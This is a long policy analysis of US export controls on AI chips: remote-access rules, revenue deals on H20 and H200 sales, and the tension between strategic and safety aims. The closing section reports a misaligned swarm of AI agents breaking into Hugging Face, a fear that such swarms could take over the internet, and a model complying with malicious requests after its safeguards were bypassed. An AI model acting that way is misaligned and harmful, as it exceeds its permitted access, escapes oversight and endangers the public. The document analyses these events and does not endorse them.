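Small orders in the capped countries (up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, per company per year) needed no license and did not count toward the cap. Companies that wanted far more could apply to become validated end users, a status that brought larger allowances in return for security measures. The basic security obligations were to begin on January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. An American cloud company with the broadest version of this status would have had to keep at least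 half of its compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one capped country.

The rule also required licenses to export the parameters of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and whose developers keep the parameters private, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

A cap works even when officials can't tell honest buyers from dishonest ones, because a country with 50,000 H100s cannot pass 500,000 on to China or rent them out to Chinese companies. But the capped group included Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India, and Morrison Foerster note that American companies and allied governments protested. The caps would also have tightened quickly as chips improved, because the limit of 790,000,000 TPP is only about 13,000 B300s.

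The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before most companies had to comply, and promised a replacement, which took eighteen months. The replacement has no national caps and relies on exporters and data centers to find out who will use the chips.

### Why renting stayed open

Export controls historically applied when something left the country or changed hands. When a company in Shenzhen rents a server in Malaysia, the server neither moves nor changes owners. A 2009 BIS opinion put cloud computing outside the regulations, and the agency confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS treated hosted software the same way, so foreigners could use a program on an American server as long as they could not download it.

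In 2009 nobody was renting thousands of chips to train a language model, and the old opinions became awkward once Chinese companies were doing so. In a January 2026 House debate, Representative Bill Huizenga objected that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, 2026).

There were two arguments against restricting rentals. Chips in a foreign data center are easier to cut off than chips in China, and a customer that rents Nvidia's chips has less reason to buy Huawei's. But a cloud provider that cuts off access to its chips cannot take back a model the customer has already copied. The parameters of Llama 3.1 take up 810 gigabytes, and a customer with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them to China in eleven minutes.

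The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted some chip renting before November 2026. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to a cloud company could require a license if the supplier knew the company would use them to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China requires the buyer to screen its customers for unauthorized remote users. The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote users that are located, or have a parent company, in China, Russia or six other places.

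### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the new rule on November 19, 2026, and it took effect the same day. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not BIS, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this happen before.

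The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the sender knows that the data center will supply restricted companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP. It does not forbid renting itself. BIS governs a service here by regulating the movement of goods, its traditional subject.

The rule covers "direct or indirect" supply, so a data center cannot avoid it by renting to a middleman who rents to a Chinese company. Middlemen are a practical concern. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data center in Johor, Malaysia.

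The limit applies to a single data center or to the combined total across several linked ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A landlord with 400 H100s for Chinese tenants in each of two linked buildings is over the limit, though neither building exceeds it alone.

A sender needs the license if, at the time of the transaction, it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, as the regulations broadly define that term. Nvidia or Dell would therefore not break the rule by selling to a data center that had no Chinese tenants and gave no sign of wanting any. If the data center later takes on Chinese tenants and exceeds the limit, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a license. Data centers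 that already had such tenants must obtain a license within 90 days to keep serving them.

A foreign product can normally fall outside US export regulations if American parts make up only a small share of its value. This rule applies whatever the share, so a controlled American chip remains covered even inside a foreign-made machine.

If a Japanese subsidiary of Alibaba applies to buy 1,000 H100s, BIS presumes denial. Yet if another Japanese company applies to buy the same chips and rent them all to Alibaba, BIS reviews the application case by case. The Treasury and the National Security Council may have wanted room to approve some rentals as a less risky substitute for sales. Nobody outside the government can know how much room BIS has to approve them until it decides some applications.

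The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that shops use to choose which products to display and social networks use to choose videos. The stated reason is that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters most to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, which run very large recommenders for customers outside China.

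Exporters now need a license for any advanced AI chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also restored an older requirement for several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

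The five-country requirement excludes chips for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent if BIS gets monthly reports on them. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in those countries. The limit on Chinese tenants is a separate requirement that also applies to American-owned data centers, including those in Johor.

Malaysia has the most at stake of the five. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government chose to accept the rule, and within a week it was preparing an advisory for data center operators.

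### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is the equivalent of

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

At its peak, an H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In training it might sustain 40% of that, or about 396 trillion. A 30-day month has 2.59 million seconds, so in a month the 758 chips perform

758 × 396 trillion × 2.59 million ≈ 8 × 10²³ operations

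AI companies no longer publish how much compute they use to train their best models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest training runs since then have probably used more. The next table shows how long various training runs would take on 758 H100s.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 758 H100s |
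|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 to 5 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 years |
| Threshold for parameters in the AI Diffusion Rule | 10²⁶ | 11 years |
| Grok 4 (2025, estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | over 50 years |
| A plausible run in late 2026 | 10²⁷ | over 100 years |

No one will train a frontier model on a rented cluster of this size. But a Chinese company could use one to train a model as good as DeepSeek's V3 in under half a year without the chips' owner needing a license, which is more troubling for supporters of the rule. V3 was among the best openly available models when it came out in December 2024. The company could also use the chips for experiments, or to adapt a model that someone else had trained.

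The limit is even less restrictive for running models. An H100 could in theory produce about 14,000 tokens per second with a model of 70 billion 8-bit parameters, if it served enough users at once. At a tenth of that rate, 758 H100s would produce about a million tokens per second, enough to serve 50,000 people at once at 20 tokens per second each. That would support a sizable business or a government agency, though not a national chatbot.

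For a tenant using newer B300s, the limit is 200 chips, which fit in three racks. The B300's TPP is based on its speed with 4-bit numbers, so in 16-bit training 200 B300s do only about two-thirds as much work as 758 H100s.

### Hard cases

A Chinese company can rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without its cloud provider needing a license, although a provider in Johor would need one. The new control covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and the rule's own summary refers to overseas data centers, so chips that stay in Virginia are not covered. The company can also take the trained model's parameters home, because the rule abolished the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting them. The American government can subpoena a provider in Virginia, but it will learn about the customer only if it asks or someone reports the customer. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John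 Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026 to encourage such reports. The bill would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

Now suppose the company rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected landlords in Japan, South Korea and Europe. Its 3,500 chips are more than four times the limit, yet every landlord is below it. The split barely affects running a model, because each site can answer its own users, but it seriously hinders training, because the chips have to pool their corrections. Researchers have reduced this problem by having distant sites exchange corrections only once every few hundred steps. If the tenant connects the five sites with its own software, they arguably become linked data centers. But the landlords might not know about one another, and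 without that knowledge none of them has broken the rule. By contrast, ten small Chinese startups that each rent 80 H100s in the same building together exceed the limit, although none of them could train anything remarkable.

A cluster used for recommendations is the hardest to police. If a Chinese video company ran its recommender on 10,000 rented H100s in Europe, the cluster would be 13 times the limit but exempt. The company could train a language model the size of Llama 3.1 on the same chips in under four months by changing only the software. Legally, the exemption would end at once, because it depends on how the chips are used. In practice, the chips' owner sees electricity consumption and network traffic, and may not be able to tell from these which job is running.

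Recommender and language model jobs are also becoming more alike. In 2024 Meta described a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters and a design closely related to that of language models. A tenant could truthfully call such a system a recommender while using it to develop methods that carry over to language models. BIS is taking public comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and could narrow the exemption, for example by requiring tenants to keep logs of what they run.

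### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a broader solution, the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would add remote access to the activities the Commerce Department can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

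The bill would not ban anything by itself, but the power it grants goes well beyond the November 2026 rule. That power would apply to any amount of compute and would cover items under US jurisdiction wherever they are, including the 5,000 chips in Virginia. The department could also regulate the tenant directly, even if no chips were shipped or transferred. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

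It would also strengthen the legal basis for the existing rule. Lawmakers of both parties told the House that current law does not clearly cover remote access, and a data center operator could quote them to argue that BIS has stretched a law about goods to cover a service. The operator might struggle to get a court to hear this argument, because the 2018 act largely exempts export control decisions from ordinary court review.

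The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Senator David McCormick had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists the House bill as still in committee.

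## The strategic and economic aims

American officials have given at least six reasons for controlling AI chips. They want to keep the chips from China's military, stay ahead in AI, save scarce chips for American buyers, keep foreign developers dependent on American technology, raise money, and have something to trade in negotiations. Many officials have endorsed several of these aims at once, usually citing national security. But each aim calls for a different rule, so the rules and their exceptions are evidence of which aims the government was pursuing.

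### Six aims and who stated them

Denying military use has the widest support. In the preamble to its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed the uses it feared: better weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, told a hearing on December 3, 2026, that she had not met an American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

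Keeping a lead in AI is a broader aim, because it also calls for restrictions on Chinese companies with no military customers. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained this aim in a speech three weeks before the first chip controls. Under its earlier "sliding scale" approach, the United States had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For advanced logic and memory chips, Sullivan (2022) said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He presented the controls as part of an industrial strategy that also included $52 billion for American chipmaking and research. He had also concluded from technology controls on Russia that such measures could "impose costs on adversaries" and gradually weaken their armed forces.

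The third aim is to keep scarce chips for domestic buyers. If TSMC's production lines are full, making a chip for Shanghai may delay one for a data center in Texas. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepted the principle at the December hearing. Huang (2026) wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that America should get the most advanced chips first "and be able to access more of them than ...". This aim would justify serving domestic buyers first even if every foreign buyer were an ally.

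Keeping foreigners dependent on American technology requires selling to them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software written for them. According to Quartz's version of the interview, the United States would sell China its "fourth best" chip and stay a step ahead of what Chinese companies could build. *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, also opposed selling China the best chips but wanted to take market share from Huawei. Huang applied the same idea worldwide in his testimony, saying that the country is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology".

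President Trump stated the revenue aim when he said of the H200 that "the United States is getting 25 percent of the chips" in dollar value (quoted in Dong, 2026, *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*).

The last aim is leverage in trade talks, since the other side will make concessions to have a control lifted. Lutnick said of the H20 that "we put that in the trade deal with the magnets", according to The Japan Times. The magnets contain rare earths, metals for which China is almost the only supplier.

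The table gives the kind of control each aim would lead to if it were the only one.

| Aim | Who faces restrictions | Which chips | Paid exceptions | When the control ends | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny military use | Armed forces, spy agencies and likely suppliers to them | Any that help with weapons or intelligence | No | The threat passes, or China can make enough equivalent chips | Chinese forces lack compute they need |
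| Keep a lead | All Chinese AI developers | The best ones, and large volumes of older ones | No | Chips stop deciding who leads | The distance between American and Chinese AI |
| Supply domestic buyers | All foreign buyers | Whatever is scarce | Possibly, since a charge discourages foreign orders | The shortage ends | Short waits for American customers |
| Keep foreigners dependent | Few buyers | Only those far better than local chips | No, a charge helps local rivals | Limits rise as local chips improve | American share of foreign markets |
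| Raise revenue | Buyers who will pay to get in | Those with high demand and few substitutes | Yes | Never, while money comes in | Dollars collected |
| Gain leverage | The country across the table | Those it wants most | Yes, in concessions | A deal is signed | What the other side gives up |

### The H20 and the 15% payment

The US government restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 for a military reason, that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Officials told the company that the license requirement would stay "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. Three months after imposing the restriction, the government promised the company licenses.

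Trade relations had changed in those three months, while the H20 had stayed the same. China had responded to Trump's tariffs by cutting off rare earth exports, which hurt American carmakers and defense companies. In late May the United States blocked sales of chip design software and aircraft parts to China, then eased those restrictions as part of a truce. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) describes the H20 decision as part of the same bargaining.

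China's commerce ministry disagreed, saying that Washington had approved the H20 on its own initiative, according to Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says*. Both governments had a motive for their version, since Lutnick needed to show that the concession had gained something in return and Beijing did not want to owe a favor. The sequence of events fits Lutnick's account, but he had also defended the sale as a way to create dependence, which would have been a reason to allow it without getting any magnets. An open trade of this kind was unusual, and some former officials have pointed out that it could be seen as a break with the past American practice of refusing to negotiate with China on such terms, according to the Congressional Research Service.

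On August 11, 2025, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of their H20 and MI308 chips in China. He said he wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "to pay us as a country something" in return for the export licenses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" that other industries might follow. Ray Wang, a chip analyst, said the payment looked like an afterthought because the government had signaled weeks earlier that it would grant the licenses.

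The arrangement had no clear legal form. The White House said the Commerce Department was still working out its legality and mechanics, according to Tom's Hardware, and Nvidia told investors in late August that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the following quarter, after Chinese officials had discouraged purchases, so a 15 percent share would have been about $7.5 million.

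Critics objected mostly to the principle. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said the deal signaled to allies and China that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". The economist Derek Scissors told Fortune (2025) that risking security for tax revenue has the same effect as cutting the defense budget. The deal is hard to defend on grounds of military denial, because Nvidia's 15% payment does not change how well an H20 works in a supercomputer. Either the April restriction was unnecessary or the August payment did not fix the problem.

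### The H200 and the 25% duty

When Trump allowed sales of the H200 in December 2025, he raised the government's share to 25%, and this time his officials found a legal mechanism for collecting it. The January 2026 rule means the chips must pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, and the government collects its share as a US import duty.

The duty covers imports of the H200 and similar chips, but because of its exemptions it falls almost entirely on chips that will be re-exported. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the proclamation that created the duty, exempts chips for American data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. The Commerce Secretary can also exempt other uses that strengthen the American supply chain.

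The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund importers can normally claim when they re-export goods. Trump's steel and aluminum duties have the same clause, so it may be standard wording. But without the clause, Nvidia could have reclaimed nearly all of the 25% duty once the chips left for China.

Trump based the duty on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. His stated concern was that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds it debatable whether a duty on chips bound for China addresses that threat. The chips enter the country only because BIS requires it, so the government may be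 "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", while the law allows it to impose tariffs to adjust imports. A defender could answer that Nvidia can avoid the duty by having the chips made in America, as the proclamation intends. The Supreme Court has also accepted fees and duties under Section 232 in general.

Another obstacle is the export control law, under which "no fee may be charged in connection with" a license application. Thea Kendler, who ran export licensing policy at BIS under Biden, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the authority for the 15% payment was "murky" even if the payment was a side deal. Dong, a lawyer at an advocacy group for safe technology, argues that the 25% duty also breaks the ban, because the government has only moved collection from the licensing desk to customs. That is a fair description of the practice, but the ban refers to the "submission, processing, or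 consideration" of applications, and a court could read those words as covering only charges for paperwork. No court appears to have interpreted them.

The constitutional objection rests on the Export Clause: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." A group of House members quoted it in a September 2025 letter opposing the 15% payment (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025). The Supreme Court has read the clause broadly. It struck down taxes on shipping documents and marine insurance for exports, though it allowed an ordinary income tax on an exporter. The Court also permits user fees, but they must match the cost of a government service, and a charge of 25% of a chip's value clearly doesn't.

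The Constitution's Export Clause applies less clearly to the H20, which can go directly from Taiwan to China without entering a U.S. state, than to the H200, which must be shipped from the United States. Routing the H200 through the United States gave the government an import to tax, but it also strengthened the argument that the government is taxing an export. This is probably the most serious legal problem, because Congress could repeal the ban on license fees but could not authorize an export tax.

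A court may never rule. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, since the government could refuse the licenses if it lost. Dong lists others who might have the right to sue, among them cloud companies that lose Chinese tenants, AI companies whose Chinese competitors get the chips, and states that tax Nvidia's profits. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked only for company records.

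If Nvidia sold China a million H200s at an assumed customs value of $30,000 each, the duty would bring in $7.5 billion, or about 0.15% of annual federal revenue. That is a large sum for one product, but too small to explain a change in security policy by itself. The duty probably mattered more because it made the sales easier to defend at home.

### American buyers first

The January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 exports also contains the clearest protection for domestic supply. That protection comes from the certifications exporters must make about American orders, foundry capacity and the 50% volume cap.

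The condition on delays covers all the exporter's advanced chips. If Nvidia is late with B300s for a data center in Texas, it is not supposed to fill an H200 order from Shanghai that would add to the delay. The foundry condition is even stricter if officials take it literally. TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips with the same process, according to Dong, and its advanced lines are full. Nvidia could comply by selling H200s it already has, or by taking capacity from chips meant for Japan or Europe, since the condition protects only users in the United States.

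The 50% cap is based on every unit shipped to American customers since the product's launch. If they have received a million H200s, Nvidia could send 500,000 to China, a total of 7.9 billion TPP. That is ten times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a country like Poland import over three years. The H200 cap will hardly grow, because American buyers have mostly moved on to Blackwell chips. But each product has its own cap, so China could also import H100s and AMD's MI325X, and the rule sets no limit on the total across products.

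BIS gave two reasons for these conditions. It wanted to prevent China's computing capability from exceeding American "capabilities or supply capacity", and to avoid harm to the foundry capacity that serves American users. Other conditions are meant to keep the chips from military and intelligence uses. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for such uses, and a Chinese cloud company that receives them needs permission before passing models trained on them to undisclosed users. The duty adds revenue as an aim, so the H200 policy has at least four, and the government could defend it to almost any audience. This also means that no single result would count as failure, because the government can say it protected the American lead if China buys few chips, or point to Chinese dependence and revenue if it buys many.

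### The November 2026 rule and the Xi meeting

BIS released its rule on remote access on Monday, November 16, 2026, the day Trump left for Asia. He was due to meet Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that Thursday, the day the rule formally took effect. The meeting would be their third of the year, during what Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, called a fragile trade truce. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) observed that Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology before such meetings, which suggests the rule may have been meant as leverage in the talks.

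Events in Washington better explain the date. Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before over his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, note that he was back as chief executive by the December hearing. The scandal drew attention to a months-long dispute inside the administration. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, report that Trump had approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on November 5, but Lutnick stalled each time. At the November meeting, they report, Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer wanted to act, while Lutnick warned that doing so "will start a trade war with China".

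*Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) relies on six unnamed sources and presents Lutnick's opponents favorably. It includes the Commerce Department's denial that Bessent confronted Lutnick. But public records are consistent with this account. Commerce had not added a company to the Entity List in more than a year, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule.

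If the account is right, concern for the trade talks had been holding the controls back. China has leverage too, and a government that needs Chinese magnets has to consider what it will lose by imposing a new control. Officials were already preparing for a Chinese response when the rule came out, according to the Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

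The rule could still be useful in negotiations, whatever its intended purpose. It is an interim rule, officials review applications case by case, and data centers that already serve Chinese tenants have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. Trump could therefore offer Xi generous approvals without changing the rule. If Chinese companies begin to receive licenses soon after a trade deal, that would be good evidence that the rule was meant as leverage.

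Officials don't divide neatly into hawks and dealmakers. Bessent pushed for the crackdown in 2026, but in 2025 he had praised the 15% payment and defended chip sales to China, saying "we do not want the standard to become Chinese".

### Chokepoints and profit shifting

Two academic theories help explain why a government would use chips in these ways. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the first in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that global networks of finance, data and production tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it and cut others off. Their main examples were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

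The theory fits the chip controls well. The United States can apply its rules to TSMC's factories because they use American equipment. It can also monitor access to chips as well as block it, since it now requires lists of remote users and monthly reports on some shipments. The theory also explains why China responded with controls on rare earths, where it holds a similar position. But the theory explains where a state's power comes from better than how the state chooses to use it. A state that controls a chokepoint can deny access, tax sales or bargain, and Washington did all three with the H20 within five months.

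The second theory comes from *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, a 1985 paper by the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer. It models two firms in different countries that sell the same product in a third country. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. If one government subsidizes its firm's exports, that firm produces more, the rival's best response is to produce less, and profit moves from the rival to the subsidized firm. The gain can exceed the cost of the subsidy.

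To see what this implies for chips, suppose both firms have the same unit cost, and the price exceeds that cost by 12 minus the total number of units sold. With no policy, each firm sells 4 units at a margin of 4 per unit and earns 16. The table compares this with a subsidy of 3 per unit, a tax of 3 per unit and an export ban. The home country's gain is its firm's profit plus any tax revenue, minus any subsidy.

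| Home government's policy | Home sales | Rival's sales | Home country's gain | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Subsidy of 3 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Tax of 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Export ban | 0 | 6 | 0 | 36 |

If Nvidia is the home firm and Huawei the rival, the model captures the economic core of the dependence argument, because a ban gives Huawei the whole market while a 25% duty gives it only part. The model therefore implies a policy close to the opposite of US policy since 2022.

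Several of the assumptions behind this advice are wrong for AI chips. Huawei can't simply expand to fill the gap, because the controls on chipmaking equipment limit what Chinese foundries can produce. Nvidia's supply is also limited, so an H200 sold in China may replace another sale instead of adding to the total. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that if firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, the best policy is usually an export tax, which would favor something like the 25% duty. Most importantly, the model counts only money and gives no weight to what the customer does with the product, which is the reason for denying sales.

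### Aims that work against each other

Three of the aims call for fewer chips in China: military denial, a lead in AI and, while chips are scarce, domestic supply. Revenue and dependence both require sales, but every dollar of duty collected makes Huawei's chips more attractive and so weakens dependence. Using access to chips as leverage also works against dependence. Chinese companies that lost access to the H20 in April, regained it in July and saw it become the subject of a revenue deal in August had good reason to look for a supplier that Washington could not cut off.

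The sharpest conflict is between denying China advanced AI and making it dependent on American chips. Chinese developers will rely on American chips only if they are good and plentiful enough to build a business on, but such chips are also good enough to train the models that denial is supposed to prevent. Lutnick's answer was to sell chips slightly better than China's own, which limits the quality of each chip but not the number sold.

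The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) tried to close this gap in a letter to Lutnick. It proposed selling China only chips marginally better than the best it could produce in commercial volumes, and capping its total computing power at 10% of America's. The committee thought this would prolong Chinese dependence while slowing China's most advanced AI work.

The two limits work together only while Chinese production is small. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and the cap therefore allows China 10. If Chinese factories supply 2 of them, American companies can sell the other 8, and most of China's compute is American. If Chinese factories supply 8, American companies can sell only 2. Once Chinese factories supply all 10, the cap allows no American sales, but American rules cannot stop those factories from supplying more. Washington would then have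 to raise the cap or lose American companies' Chinese customers.

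## How these aims differ from AI safety

A safety aim is to prevent harm from AI regardless of who builds it, while a strategic aim concerns who has the AI. If a company loses control of an AI system that then shuts down hospitals, patients are harmed whatever the company's nationality. Better missile guidance is a strategic concern because American officials fund it for their own military but fear China having it. By this definition, none of the six aims that officials have given for the chip controls is a safety aim, although keeping chips from China's military comes close.

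### Misuse by a hostile state

Strategic and safety aims overlap where a government might use AI to do harm on purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule lists only deliberate harms, not accidents or loss of control. Better conventional weapons are a purely strategic concern, because the US government builds them too. An engineered virus is also a safety concern, because the infection would spread across borders and the knowledge of how to make it could leak to people whom no government controls.

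Chinese companies also often release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites a US government center's test of DeepSeek's R1-0528 model. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. If chip controls delay such models, they also delay terrorists' access to a useful tool, which is a real safety benefit. But the danger comes from how DeepSeek trains and releases its models. Chip controls would not stop an American company from publishing the parameters of an equally compliant model.

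### Three tests of the rules

Suppose the most careful AI developer in the world were Chinese. Officials would have good reason to let it buy chips on safety grounds, but its care might add to the strategic risk, because an army would rather have an AI system that reliably follows orders. A developer's care makes no difference under the rules as written. BIS would apply a presumption of denial if the developer's Singapore subsidiary applied for 1,000 H100s, while a reckless startup in Tokyo with no restricted parent company could buy them without a license. The conditions for selling H200s to China cover military use, remote users and American supply, but not how the buyer tests its models.

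The government can also sell access for a fee, as it does with the 25% duty on the H200. A fee can serve safety in the way a pollution tax does, if everyone pays it and it rises with the expected harm. The duty instead rises with the price of the chip, and American data centers are exempt. But a fee does no more to keep chips from China's military than it does to prevent accidents, so selling access mainly distinguishes the aim of raising money from the other aims. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that the mere possibility of trading controls away undermines their security purpose, because allies have less reason to cooperate and companies keep up their Chinese business in the hope that the rules will loosen.

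The export controls don't limit domestic companies. An American company can fill a data center in Texas with B300s and train whatever it likes. Yet American companies have had serious accidents. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet. He acknowledges that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents. Chip export rules could not have prevented any of these incidents.

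Defenders of the controls can reasonably reply that other laws should govern American companies and that export controls are only half of a safety policy. But they still need to explain how slowing China makes American AI safer.

### The argument that a lead buys safety

Amodei has argued for the controls on both strategic and safety grounds. His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, made the strategic case. It argued that if China got millions of chips, both countries would have extremely powerful AI, and China might put more of its talent and capital into military uses. If China did not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He said the goal was to keep authoritarian countries from "gaining military dominance". He also thought a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can help build better ones.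 That would mean using the lead to develop AI faster.

A year later, Amodei gave the lead a safety purpose in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that denying chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies would give democracies a buffer of a few years, which they could use to build AI more carefully. At the time, he hoped for only a "slight moderation" in the pace and considered a substantial slowdown untenable. By September 2026 he wanted companies to slow down, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He had earlier expected that same process to make the lead last. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong.

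The buffer makes the world safer if four things are true:

- The controls lengthen the American lead.
- The leader spends the extra time on caution.
- The follower does not cut corners to catch up.
- The two countries can still reach an agreement.

### Do the controls lengthen the lead?

The usual objection to the controls is that Chinese engineers learn to do more with less when chips are scarce. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a January 2025 Brookings article, written after DeepSeek's breakthrough, which argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress in this way.

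Amodei replies that efficiency does not replace chips, because American companies adopt the same methods and apply them to more hardware. If a new method doubles what every chip can do, a company with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective compute. Anthropic adds that finding such methods also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments.

This answer is convincing as long as the Americans can learn the methods. They could learn DeepSeek's because the company published them. But Anthropic itself observes that Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models private. If they keep their methods secret too, only they will benefit from them.

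The argument also depends on how long the lead is. Amodei says it is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and Anthropic thinks tighter controls and an end to distillation could extend it to 12 to 24 months.

### Does the leader spend the lead on caution?

A lead in AI does not improve safety by itself. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper, uses a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which AI is safe only while the capability a developer can handle safely stays above the capability it has reached. Racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. A leader that keeps going at full speed gains no time at any level, however far behind its rivals are.

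*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of the problem. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

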